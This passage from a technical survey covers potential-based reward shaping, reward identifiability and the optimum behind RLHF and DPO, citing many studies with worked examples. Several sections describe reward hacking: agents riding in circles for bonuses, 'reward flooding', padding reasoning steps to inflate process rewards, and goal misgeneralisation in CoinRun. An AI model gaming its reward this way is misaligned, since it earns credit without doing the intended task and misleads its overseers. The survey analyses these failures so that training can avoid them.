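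Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that only potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, alone or together, preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. Klassen shows how other changes can fail in a simplified bicycle task where each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. If each step forward also adds a bonus of 3, a rider can gain 1 point per round trip forever by stepping forward and back. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back subtracts an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2 points. A bonus not based on a potential may still be harmless in a particular environment, such as one where the agent cannot go back.

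### Why learning speed can still change

In tabular Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the starting values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that go through the same experiences. The first receives the shaping bonus. The second doesn't, but every entry for state s in its table starts out higher by Φ(s). At each step, the bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's update, and the higher starting values add the same amount to the second agent's. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Since this difference is the same for all actions in a state, agents that choose actions based on the differences between their values behave identically.

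Under the conditions in the previous section, tabular Q-learning eventually overcomes any starting values, but those values can greatly affect how long it takes. Wiewiora notes that when an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, optimistic values keep the growth polynomial. The choice of potential can therefore speed up learning or slow it down.

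The theorem does not guarantee any particular speed-up, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists convergence "5–50× faster" when rewards are rare as a theoretical guarantee of potential-based shaping. A gain of that size is possible, but it depends on the potential, the task and the training algorithm.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof works only if the term for the last state disappears. In language model training, responses end and γ is usually 1, so discounting does not remove that term. The designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025) credit this condition to Grześ (2017) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and note that it also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short.

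Suppose response A to a prompt is worth 1 and response B is worth 0. The potential is 0 at the prompt and at the end of A, but 1.5 at the end of B. The bonuses add up to 0 for A and 1.5 for B, so B's total of 1.5 exceeds A's total of 1. Setting B's final potential to zero makes its last bonus cancel the earlier ones, so A is again the better choice.

Hounwanou and colleagues appear to make this error in their example. A constant potential of 1 should have lowered the best return from 0.9 to −0.1, but they report 0.71, which is the result if the end state keeps its potential, worth 0.81 after two steps of discounting. The error did no harm because their problem has only one end state. In a language model, every complete response is a different end state, so the same error could do harm.

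When the final potential is zero and γ is 1, the bonuses for any response add up to −Φ(prompt). Potential-based shaping can therefore move reward from one token to another, but it cannot change the difference in total reward between two responses to the same prompt. A quick way to check any claim of invariance is to add up the bonuses over a complete response and see whether the total depends on which response was given.

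### Scale, offset and the KL penalty

The same argument applies to RLHF with a KL penalty, which the original theorem does not include. For each prompt, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every policy's expected reward without changing its KL divergence, so the best trade-off between reward and divergence stays the same.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number does change that trade-off. With β at 0.1, the penalty is again 0.46 points for a model that always gives one response to which the reference policy assigned a probability of 1%. If this response scores 0.3 points above the reference policy's average, the model does better by keeping to the reference policy. If the designer doubles all rewards, the gain rises to 0.6 points, which exceeds the penalty, so the model does better by always giving the response. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimum as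 halving β.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward leave various quantities derived from it unchanged. These invariances also determine how much one can infer about a reward from behaviour.

Some training algorithms remove scale and offset themselves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for RLVR, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, write it, each response gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

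advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Rewards of 100, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages, as do rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 10. Because GRPO applies the KL penalty separately, multiplying all rewards by ten no longer weakens the penalty.

The drawback is that a trivial difference in reward on one prompt can influence training as much as the difference between right and wrong on another. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 also produce advantages of 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others.

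GRPO in this form also gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on the response's total reward. Potential-based bonuses with a final potential of zero add the same total to every response in the group. Subtracting the mean removes this total, so the bonuses don't affect this kind of training, not even its speed. If adding a bonus to the total reward changes the result, the bonus must have changed the differences between the responses' total rewards.

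### Tests in games and robot tasks

Müller and Kudenko tested how much a change that should not matter in theory affects a trained network. They added a constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones. With γ at 0.99, lowering these potentials by 100 adds 1 to the reward for every step that does not end the episode and 100 to the reward for the step that does. Every episode therefore gains a discounted total of 100, however long it lasts, so the optimal policies stay the same.

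They trained DQN ten times per setting on two classic control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step. Agents with an offset of zero or less learned faster than agents without shaping and ended with better policies, while agents with a positive offset scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, the agent drives an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it loses 1 point per step. Agents solved this task reliably only with offsets of 0 and 1. The offset of 1, which cancels the penalty for each step, worked best.

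The prediction that the trained agent would be unchanged was wrong. The likely reason is the one Wiewiora found for tabular agents. An untrained DQN usually estimates values between −1 and 1 in these tasks, and the offset determines whether an action looks better or worse than the alternatives after the agent first tries it. In a small tabular grid world with a reward only at the goal, agents converged within 250,000 steps only when the offset matched the starting values.

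Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can itself interfere with learning. In a version of the grid world where each step gave a reward of −1, the best offset made the other potentials strongly negative, so the agent received a large bonus whenever an episode ended. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. This policy isn't optimal, but those agents didn't learn a better one before training ended.

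Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested the theorem's prediction more directly. A small vision-language model judged which of two images was closer to the goal of a robot task. The researchers trained a network on these judgements and used its scores as potentials. They compared this with an existing method that adds similarly learned scores directly to the reward. The comparison covered seven simulated tasks, with five training runs per method.

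The judgements were poor, with accuracy between 48% and 75% depending on the task. Agents still learned faster with the potentials than with the original reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on the two where accuracy was at chance level. Adding the scores directly worked about as well on two tasks, but interfered with learning on three others, where agents could settle on worse policies.

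In a further experiment on opening a door, the team replaced the vision-language model with a program that they could set to different levels of accuracy, and trained 20 agents at each level. Even when every judgement was wrong, the agents learned the task, although they started more slowly than agents without shaping. In these tasks, the prediction that a bad potential leaves the goal intact held. The comparison with direct scores suggests that the form of the bonus was responsible, though the two methods also differed in how they obtained and scaled the scores.

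The potentials in these experiments changed during training. The terms still cancel if each bonus subtracts exactly the potential that the previous bonus added. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof that changing potentials can preserve the optimal policies. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a language model's predicted response length as a potential. It recommends keeping that potential fixed, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one that changes with the policy.

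Potential-based bonuses can also fail to help. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, studied bonuses for following written instructions in three rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They present these bonuses as potential-based, and therefore as leaving the optimal policy unchanged. The bonuses helped plain PPO, which could not get through the rooms without them. But agents that received them for partly following an instruction learned more slowly than agents with a good exploration method and no bonuses.

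Bonuses without the potential form can greatly lower or raise an agent's success rate. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write reward code for agents in small grid worlds, with ten runs per condition. The code often failed through "reward flooding", in which an agent can accumulate bonuses without completing the task. In a room with lava, the success rate was 64% without shaping and 38% with the first version of the code, though results varied widely between runs. In a larger room where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% after the language model had revised its code using feedback from short training runs. The converse theorem shows only that bonuses without the potential form are unsafe in some environment, so it does not predict whether they will fail in a particular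 one.

### Spreading a reward over the tokens of a response

RLHF normally gives the reward model's score at the last token, which makes it hard to tell which earlier tokens deserve credit. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the score among the response's tokens using the reward model's attention weights, so a token with 5% of the attention receives 5% of the score. These weights show how much each token contributed to the reward model's internal calculation.

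The paper proves invariance by treating these per-token rewards as potential-based bonuses added to the original reward. The potential of a partial response is the final score times the share of attention so far. It reaches the full score at the last token instead of returning to zero, so the total reward is twice the original. Without a KL penalty, doubling the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but with one it has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β.

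The experiments avoided this problem by keeping the total reward for each response constant. Proving invariance then doesn't require potentials. With γ at 1, each response has the same total as before, so every policy has the same expected reward and KL penalty. If γ were 0.99, a point given 100 tokens before the end would count 2.7 times as much as a point given at the end, and the argument would fail.

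The researchers compared three ways of distributing the same score, using PPO with the same settings. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task and model | By attention | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

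On film reviews, training with attention weights reached ordinary RLHF's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. It also achieved higher reward at almost every level of KL divergence. When the researchers required longer reviews, ordinary RLHF became unstable and some runs collapsed, while all the methods that gave intermediate rewards remained stable. On dialogue, an automated judge preferred the attention-trained model's responses to the ordinary RLHF model's 69% of the time.

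The three versions have the same optimum but produced noticeably different models. The researchers had expected any improvement to come from easier optimisation, and their measurements support this. In the dialogue task, PPO's estimates of future reward became accurate sooner with the denser rewards. Spreading the reward evenly achieved most of the gain in that task, so the attention weights mattered less than giving rewards before the end.

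Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, instead divide the score using Shapley values from game theory. They remove parts of a response, measure how the reward model's score changes, and credit each phrase or sentence with its average contribution. These values add up to the original score, so the optimum is again unchanged when γ is 1. Unlike attention weights, they can also be negative, so training can penalise a bad sentence in a good response. Cao and colleagues report faster learning and higher final rewards than with ordinary RLHF or attention weights.

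### Rewarding the steps of an argument

Process rewards score the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. If training simply adds up the scores, a model can raise its total by writing more steps. Ten steps scoring 0.9 each give 9 points, and padding the reasoning to twenty such steps gives 18. The bicycle agent that rode in circles exploited the same weakness. Rewarding each step by the change in a potential removes this weakness, because the total no longer depends on the number of steps.

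*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping as a guide for training models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The paper's ideal potential rises as long as the steps are valid and collapses at the first error. It claims no formal guarantee, because the true value of a partial proof is unknown. But the theorem holds even for an inaccurate potential, as long as the rewards used in training are differences in some potential that ends at zero.

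Zhang and colleagues' reward for good reasoning does not meet this condition. They trained a model to judge the quality of a chain of reasoning, and reduced the reward for a correct answer by up to 20% if the reasoning was poor. Wrong answers still received 0. Under the original reward, a correct answer with poor reasoning is as good as any other correct answer, but under the new reward it is worse, so their claim that the change preserves the set of optimal policies is not quite right.

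The change is fairly safe in the tabular setting, because the best policy still answers correctly wherever it can. A network that cannot always be right might face a trade-off between accuracy and reward. Suppose one style of reasoning is right 90% of the time and earns 0.82 per correct answer, while another is right 80% of the time and earns 0.98. Their average rewards are 0.74 and 0.78, so training would favour the less accurate style.

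This did not show up in the average results. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 24.2% on mathematics and 31.8% on science and general reasoning, compared with 20.4% and 27.9% when only the answer counted. Using an existing process reward model in the same formula gave 23.2% and 29.8%. GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason. When all the responses in a group are correct, a plain check gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. With the quality score, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation makes these small differences count as much as large ones.

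Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a stronger claim of invariance, which fails when the bonuses are added up. The method trains a small network to give better responses a higher bonus, and adds the bonus to the reward model's score. Chu correctly notes that the total bonus depends only on the first and last states, but wrongly concludes that it does not depend on the policy. The policy chooses the last state, which is the finished response, and nothing in the method sets that state's potential to zero.

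Chu reports that the bonus raised a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, from 84.3% with ordinary GRPO to 90.8%. GRPO cancels any bonus that is the same for every response, so the improvement cannot have come from policy-invariant shaping. Changing the objective may have been an improvement if the new scores reflect quality better than the original reward model did, but the 1999 theorem does not guarantee that it was.

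## Reward identifiability: what behaviour and preferences reveal about a reward

A designer who can't write down a good reward may try to infer one from an agent's behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or from people's choices between responses, as in RLHF. Many rewards can fit the same evidence. A reward is identifiable to the extent that the evidence rules out the alternatives, and several theorems describe which alternatives remain even with unlimited data.

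### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be better than the others excludes this reward, but many other rewards still fit the behaviour.

Suppose an observer watches the agent in the two-room problem switch from A to B and then stay there. The observer knows that switching earns 0 and wants to find a, the reward for staying in A, and b, the reward for staying in B. Staying in A forever has a return of a/(1 − γ), while moving to B and staying there has a return of γb/(1 − γ). So if b is positive, switching is better whenever γb is greater than a. With γ at 0.5, b must be more than twice a. This is true of the actual rewards, 1 and 3, but also of 0 and 3, and of −100 and 0.01.

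An observer who only wants to copy the agent can use any of these rewards, but they lead to different behaviour if the situation changes. With γ at 0.2, for example, switching is better only if b is more than five times a. An agent with rewards of 1 and 3 would now stay in A, while an agent with rewards of 0 and 3 would still switch.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows what several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent or person makes choices. In the table below, a noisily rational agent chooses actions with probabilities given by a softmax over their values, so it takes better actions more often, but not always.

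| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it can't reveal | When they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Harmless for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but can mislead in a new one |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of one action | Harmless in the same environment, but the second change can mislead in a new one |
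| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential-based shaping with the same potential for every starting state | Harmless unless the agent reaches new situations or discounts differently |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | The changes in the row above, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and sometimes others | Can change the best policy if outcomes are random |

The first row assumes that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. An action it never takes must therefore be worse than the optimal ones, which rules out the zero reward, under which all actions are equally good. Actual runs also provide no evidence about situations that no run can reach.

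When the reward depends on where the agent ends up, it can be moved between the possible results of an action. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, and its average reward is 5. The rewards for the two places could be 5 + x and 5 − x for any x, and the agent would behave the same way. In a new environment where the first place has a 90% probability, the average becomes 5 + 0.8x, which could be any number. The paper proves that the learned reward can be wrong by any amount wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, as in the two-room problem.

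Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones. If a person always ranks a good outcome above a fair one and a fair one above a bad one, the rewards might be 10, 9 and 0, or they might be 10, 1 and 0. The difference matters because a gamble with equal chances of the good and bad outcomes is worth 5, which is worse than the fair outcome in the first case and better in the second. If the person instead makes more mistakes when two outcomes are closer in value, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are, provided the observer has the right formula for the mistakes.

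### Evidence from several environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the ambiguity for noisily rational agents by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. They prove that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward fits both those values and the observed policy. Behaviour depends on immediate reward and future value together, so a single policy can't separate them.

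A second discount factor can separate them, because it changes how much the future counts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two policies for the same reward can determine it up to a constant added everywhere, if the policies come from different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities. The two-room problem has four rewards, and each noisily rational policy provides two numbers. Observing the agent at γ = 0.5 and again at γ = 0.2 is enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments suffice, based on the rank of a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors.

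Each observation of an optimal agent reveals less. If the agent switches when γ is 0.5 and stays in A when γ is 0.2, the observer learns that a/b lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Each test of a discount factor in the middle of the remaining range halves that range. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove a similar result for an observer who can freely choose the environment's transition probabilities. Such an observer can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a small number of well-chosen experiments.

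These results depend on accurate knowledge of the agent and its environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that if the equations are poorly conditioned, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Not knowing the discount factors is also a serious problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested pairs of discount factors in a small problem and found, for every pair, a reward that reproduced the behaviour of two expert agents. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

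### When nobody knows how rational the agent is

People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for the way a person turns a reward into behaviour. They show that any reward fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner.

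For example, a person's behaviour could come from a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour, with a reward of zero. It could also come from a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, or from one that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does. In general, reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged. A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but consistently chooses moves that work against that goal.

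Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the strange explanations can fit the behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. A program for any of the three explanations above needs little more than a description of the person's behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes, so it is probably longer. The argument requires a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is short.

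They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that behaviour alone can't supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they presumably share some such assumptions. RLHF uses a very simple one, the Bradley-Terry model, in which people make random mistakes but no systematic ones. If raters prefer longer answers because they mistake length for quality, the reward model will give longer answers higher rewards. More comparisons by the same raters would only reinforce this error.

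### Why scores for different prompts aren't comparable

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, and in RLHF both responses answer the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore doesn't affect training, even if the constant differs between prompts, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. In the table above, all starting states share a potential because the theorem allows comparisons between runs with different starting states. RLHF data doesn't include such comparisons.

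The two reward models below fit the same data equally well. Both give a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer on prompt 1, and an 88% chance on prompt 2.

| Response | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first answer | 2 | 7 |
| Prompt 1, second answer | 1 | 6 |
| Prompt 2, first answer | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, second answer | 2 | −1 |

The difference is harmless when choosing between answers to one prompt, and also in RLHF with a KL penalty, for the same reason that potential-based shaping is. But it matters if a developer keeps only answers that score at least 3 as training examples. Model X would keep only the first answer to prompt 2, while model Y would keep both answers to prompt 1 and neither answer to prompt 2, and the data give no reason to prefer either selection.

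The constants can also affect which answer wins when developers combine several reward models. Suppose one model scores answers A and B as 3 and 1, and another scores them as 0 and 1. A cautious developer might use the lower of the two scores for each answer, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If the second model's scores were all 10 points higher, the lower scores would be 3 and 1, and A would win. A has the higher average in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

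This prediction applies exactly to neural networks, because the training objective depends only on score differences, however the model computes the scores. It also makes some evidence of disagreement between reward models harder to interpret. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, which gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Because these were raw scores for one answer, some of the spread could come from constants that don't affect score differences.

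### Reward models that disagree about new responses

Eisenstein and colleagues found disagreements between reward models that constants can't explain. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. From each resulting copy they trained five reward models with different seeds, making 25 per task and model size. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models agreed with people on 71.4% of held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between models.

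Each reward model then picked the best of 16 new responses to the same prompt. Two models with different original training runs picked different responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for dialogue. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt can't change which response comes first, so such constants don't explain these disagreements, though some may have been between responses of nearly equal quality. During RLHF, the models' rankings of new responses agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

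The identifiability theorems don't predict that reward models will disagree about the best response. With unlimited comparisons covering every response, Bradley-Terry data determine all the score differences within a prompt, so the models should agree. But real datasets often contain just one comparison per prompt. In a table, that comparison would give no information about a third response or any other prompt. Neural networks fill in the missing scores by generalising, and they disagree because they generalise differently.

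Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the pretrained model a reward model is built from affects how it generalises. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a possible answer. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to rank words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models built on Meta's Llama did, while the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher. In one pair of models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

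To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training and then stabilised about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference. Even then, a gap remained between these models and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. The language models showed the same tendencies before any training on preferences, in the probabilities they gave to the words.

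More data generally made the reward models more similar, as expected if the comparisons gradually ruled out alternatives. Where the data did not determine the reward, the base model influenced it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect, that reward models rank text written by their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do. The effect remained when the researchers separated the models by training data.

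High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't rule out such biases. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) notes that the best reward models agree with people's preferences 94% of the time on the first RewardBench and 84% on the second, but finds that models which reliably tell good answers from bad can be poor at recognising when two answers are equally good. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry model would give such answers equal scores, because people would choose each one half the time.

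Averaging several reward models cancels errors that differ between them but not errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a large enough ensemble leads to the policy that is best under the models' average reward, which still contains their shared bias. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but the separately pretrained members still shared some errors.

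### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Inverse reinforcement learning might also help auditors find out what a language model's training rewarded. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) tested this on two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters). They trained the models with a known reward to produce less toxic text. They then took the trained models' non-toxic outputs as examples of good behaviour and fitted a new reward that scored these outputs above toxic text.

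The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The researchers also used these rewards to train the original models again. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's probability fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward.

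These results show that the method can recover a usable reward for avoiding toxicity, but the researchers chose examples that differed in toxicity, so the results don't show that it would find an unknown goal. The method also depends on how clearly the model's behaviour reflects the reward, since accuracy for the smaller model was only 50% when the initial RLHF had gone badly.

The ambiguity also appeared in practice. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward for the smaller model after each of 60 passes through the data. They highlight eight versions that classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some heavily penalised toxic sentences, while others heavily rewarded non-toxic ones. In later training, a larger gap between the scores of toxic and non-toxic sentences would weaken the KL penalty's influence.

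Several of the same researchers later tried to measure the ambiguity. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) start with a probability distribution over possible rewards and update it with successive batches of examples. The distribution narrows as the evidence rules out alternatives. They can also use it to detect when the inferred reward for an unfamiliar prompt is uncertain. When they used the average of the final distribution in RLHF, toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward.

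That is a sensible test because it checks whether the recovered reward leads to the same behaviour, and the reward's exact values don't matter. But the distribution covers only rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed set of text features, and it depends on the assumption that the trained model's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A narrow distribution therefore shows that few rewards of this form fit the examples under that assumption. Rewards of other forms, or other assumptions about how the model chooses, might fit just as well.

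### Two goals that fit every training level

A similar ambiguity can arise when the reward is known and correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" were equally good goals during training.

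When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They compare it to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where several rewards can explain the same behaviour in the situations observed so far.

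If the comparison holds, training on levels in which the two goals conflict should resolve the ambiguity. Agents went after the coin far more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another solution, in which the agent keeps learning on the new levels without receiving any rewards there. In this game, ambiguous training levels left the goal open and more informative levels settled it, as predicted.

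Identifiability theory was less accurate in a maze game where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. This should have ruled out the corner as the goal, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A network can therefore fail to learn the right goal even when the training data identify it in principle.

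Identifiability theorems also don't determine which of several compatible goals a network will learn. Training a tabular agent would leave its entries for unfamiliar levels unchanged, so it would have no particular goal there. A network applies the features it has learned to unfamiliar levels too. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.

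Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. PPO trains one part of the network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. In CoinRun, the estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of a level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, away from where the estimates were highest. So neither "reach the wall" nor "go right" adequately describes the goal of the whole agent.

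### When chance decides

The CoinRun agents learned the same unintended goal with different random seeds, but other behaviour that a reward leaves open can vary greatly between training runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same method. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and gave no credit for admitting failure. Across the runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures.

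Even rounding errors can change the result. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and data order fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of calculations, which would have made no difference in exact arithmetic. The six versions of the model admitted between 19% and 85% of their failures.

They also taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" in some responses, without any rule for when to say it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When they instead linked the phrase to a marker in the prompt, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. The reward did not depend on the phrase in either case, but in the second the earlier training had clearly specified when to use it.

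Penalising the model for drifting from the reference policy on failed answers also made its admissions much more consistent, although the small models then solved fewer puzzles. Without such a constraint, one training run is a poor guide to how the next will behave where different behaviours earn the same reward.

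## The closed-form optimum behind RLHF and direct preference optimisation

Finding an optimal policy usually takes a long computation, but in RLHF with a KL penalty, a short formula gives it for any reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, uses this formula to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation suggests that the two methods should produce the same model, but experiments have often found differences.

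### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

For each prompt x, RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

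To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

If we substitute this expression into the objective, the reference policy cancels. For any policy π, the objective equals

β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero if π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

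Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 1%, and that response scores 0.3 points more than each of the others. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20, which raises its probability to 17%. A lead of 0.6 points would raise it to 80%. The optimal policy therefore usually falls between keeping to the reference policy and always giving the highest-scoring response.

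Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided the sum by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β ln Z(x), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

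r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β ln[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β ln[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference to predict which response a person will prefer. DPO therefore treats the language model itself as a reward model, with an implicit reward of β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It trains the language model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

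−ln σ(implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in reward into a probability.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 10%, and the trained model gives them 20% and 5%. With β at 1, the implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, which predict that people prefer the first response 80% of the time. With β at 0.1, the same probabilities predict only 53%, and the first response would have to be about a million times as probable as the second for the prediction to reach 80%. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference policy, as in RLHF.

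DPO needs only ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF has to generate new responses throughout training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue.

### What the equivalence assumes

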